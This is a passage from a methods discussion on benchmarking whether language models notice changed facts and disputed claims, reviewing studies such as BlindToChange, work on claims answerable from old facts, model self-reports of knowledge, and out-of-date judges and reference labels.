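The top row is a baseline calculated from the label counts, and it beats every model listed on early accuracy without reading anything. Llama 3.1 8B looks appropriately cautious on the earliest evidence, but its low accuracy on the latest evidence suggests that it also misjudges many claims after the facts are known. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, gives firm verdicts before there is evidence for them. GPT-5.2 adapts best of the four.

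*LiveFact* doesn't closely match the problem of disputed news. It supplies the evidence, so it doesn't test whether a model would look for it. Its labels change over six days, mostly because an event happened, and no fact-checker had issued a verdict that later turned out wrong.

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether a model with search looks for a change that nobody has asked about. The test covers deaths and departures from office, which are much simpler than disputed claims. Each change has a direct question and an indirect one. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026. The direct question was whether he is alive. The indirect one was a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword for a new book, and a model failed if it suggested Hoare.

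The test covered eight leading models. When they could use their own search tools and reason at length, nearly all answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. On the indirect questions, accuracy was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points. With less reasoning, the median gap was 40.5 points. The gaps were smaller for people who had left office, at 15.0 points with more reasoning and 18.7 with less, perhaps because models treat officeholders as likely to change.

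Most failures on questions about deaths happened because the model never searched to find out whether the person was alive. Even with more reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search on 23% of indirect questions about deaths, compared with under 8% for the other models. GPT-5.4 skipped search on 58.5% of these questions when it reasoned less, but when it reasoned more, it searched on 97.5% and did better than every other model.

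The same failure could easily happen with a disputed claim. If a user asks which local officials to invite to a panel on honest government, a model whose training data describes the mayor as a reformer who denied an unproven allegation might recommend the mayor. A full test should include indirect questions like this one, which are also easier to grade because the grader only has to check whether a name appears.

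Full Fact is developing its own benchmark. The charity argues that no independent body systematically checks whether AI services are "accurate, transparent, timely, consistent, or responsible", and its benchmark would presumably cover these five qualities. Timeliness is the one most closely related to a change in a claim's status. In an earlier trial, Full Fact questioned chatbots before and after each fact-check. That design has most of what a test of changed claims needs, but a benchmark should also publish the number of questions.

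### New claims that rest on old facts

Many testers assume that a model can't know the answer to a claim published after its cutoff. He et al. tested this assumption with 901 fact-checked claims from the last three months of 2025. They had six models write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then extracted the evidence and compared it with the evidence in the professional fact-check. They flagged a claim as one the model could probably have checked without looking anything up if the two sets of evidence were similar enough on three measures.

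They flagged between 17.09% of the claims, for GPT-5.2, and 29.30%, for Qwen3.5-122B. Some of these claims simply concerned old events. One, published in December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in Scarborough in 2022. Others needed two old facts put together. A model could reject the claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028 by combining his birth year, 2006, with the minimum age of 30. (Strictly speaking, this shows that he couldn't serve, not that he hadn't announced anything.)

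The old facts raised the models' scores. With search available, all six models scored higher on the flagged claims than on the rest, by up to 11.34 points of macro F1. The ranking also changed, with Gemini 3.0 Flash first on the flagged claims and GPT-5.2 first on the others. No model scored above 56 on the 154 claims that were new to all six by every measure.

The flags are approximate. Two human experts agreed on 97.8% of 180 sampled claims, but the two measures that compare meaning matched the experts' labels only 75.6% and 82.2% of the time. Qwen's cutoff is also unknown, so it may have trained on some of the late-2025 coverage.

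A test of changed claims needs a different check, one that confirms the model can describe the dispute but not its outcome. A model that can't describe the dispute has no old verdict to repeat. A similarity score for the whole fact-check doesn't separate recall of the dispute from recall of the outcome. In the mayor's case, the check has to test whether the model can report the plea.

### Checking what a model knew

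The easiest way to find out whether a model's training covered a claim is to ask the model, but the answer is weak evidence. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* describes a careful two-stage version of this check. The researchers needed false claims that the training of GPT-4o-mini, whose cutoff is October 2023, did not cover.

They first asked the model when each of 20 news events happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event, and which facts it could recall. They kept the eight events that the model placed after its training cutoff and couldn't describe. They then gave it 800 invented claims about those events and asked for a verdict on each and the basis for that verdict. The model reported that it had no reliable basis for 398 verdicts, general knowledge of the topic for 370, only recognition of a familiar type of conspiracy theory for 31,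 and recall of specific facts for one.

The researchers acknowledge that both stages depend on the model's own reports. One of the eight events, Project 2025, shows the problem. The model reported no reliable knowledge of this conservative plan for the US government and placed it after October 2023, but the study's own list of true claims dates it to 2022. Although most of the public argument about the plan may have come later, the model's training data probably included something about it.

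The second stage also provides little evidence about the effect of training cutoffs. The researchers repeated it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose training data runs to January 2025 and so covers the events of 2024. It reported having no basis for judging 105 of the 240 false claims in the final set, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 108. As the researchers note, nobody had ever circulated these claims, so a model could know the event well and still have no basis for judging them.

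Phukan and colleagues relied on the model's behavior instead. They asked the model each indirect question several times with search off, and kept a question only if the model recommended the dead person or former officeholder every time. A tester could do the same with disputed claims, keeping a claim whose status changed only if the model gives the old verdict every time without search. If the model then gives the new verdict with search on, the search almost certainly made the difference.

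This filter limits the test to the claims on which a model is most consistent. It also selects a different set for each model, so comparisons between models should use the claims they have in common. The filter can't be used in a test without search, because every claim that passes has already produced a stale verdict on every attempt, and the stale-verdict rate would be close to 100% for any model. For that half of the test, the tester has to rely on dates instead.

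### Judges and labels that go out of date

Few testers can read 6,000 answers, so most use another language model as a judge and give it the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that such judges often fail to follow the reference when it contradicts what they learned in training. The researchers created these contradictions by swapping in different reference answers. A test of changed claims produces them without swapping, because its correct answers are chosen to differ from those in older training data. A judge trained before September might mark "The mayor pleaded guilty" as an error and accept "The allegation is unproven". If a judge accepted half of all stale answers as current, a model with a true stale-verdict rate of 20% would appear to have a rate of 10%.

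A newer judge is less likely to make this mistake. Narrow questions should also help, since "Does the answer mention a guilty plea?" leaves less room for the judge's own opinion than "Is the answer correct?" The tester can also check the judge beforehand by having people write one stale and one current answer for each changed claim. A judge that can't tell the two apart should not grade that claim.

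Reference labels go out of date too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) studied this problem in existing benchmarks by taking questions whose answers change over time, looking up the current answers on the web, and comparing them with the benchmarks' labels and the models' answers. A model that has learned the newer fact loses a point if the label is old. This would happen often in a test of disputed claims, because the tester has chosen claims whose status tends to change.

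The test therefore needs numbered versions, and each label needs the date someone last checked it. When a claim changes again, the tester should add a line to its history and leave the earlier lines alone. Anyone can then grade an answer against the claim's status on the day the model gave it. If the appeals court in Washington rehears Anthropic's case and reverses its ruling on the Pentagon's designation, the tester should still mark an answer from early December 2026 correct for reporting the designation as in force, but should mark the same answer wrong if the model gives it a month after the reversal.
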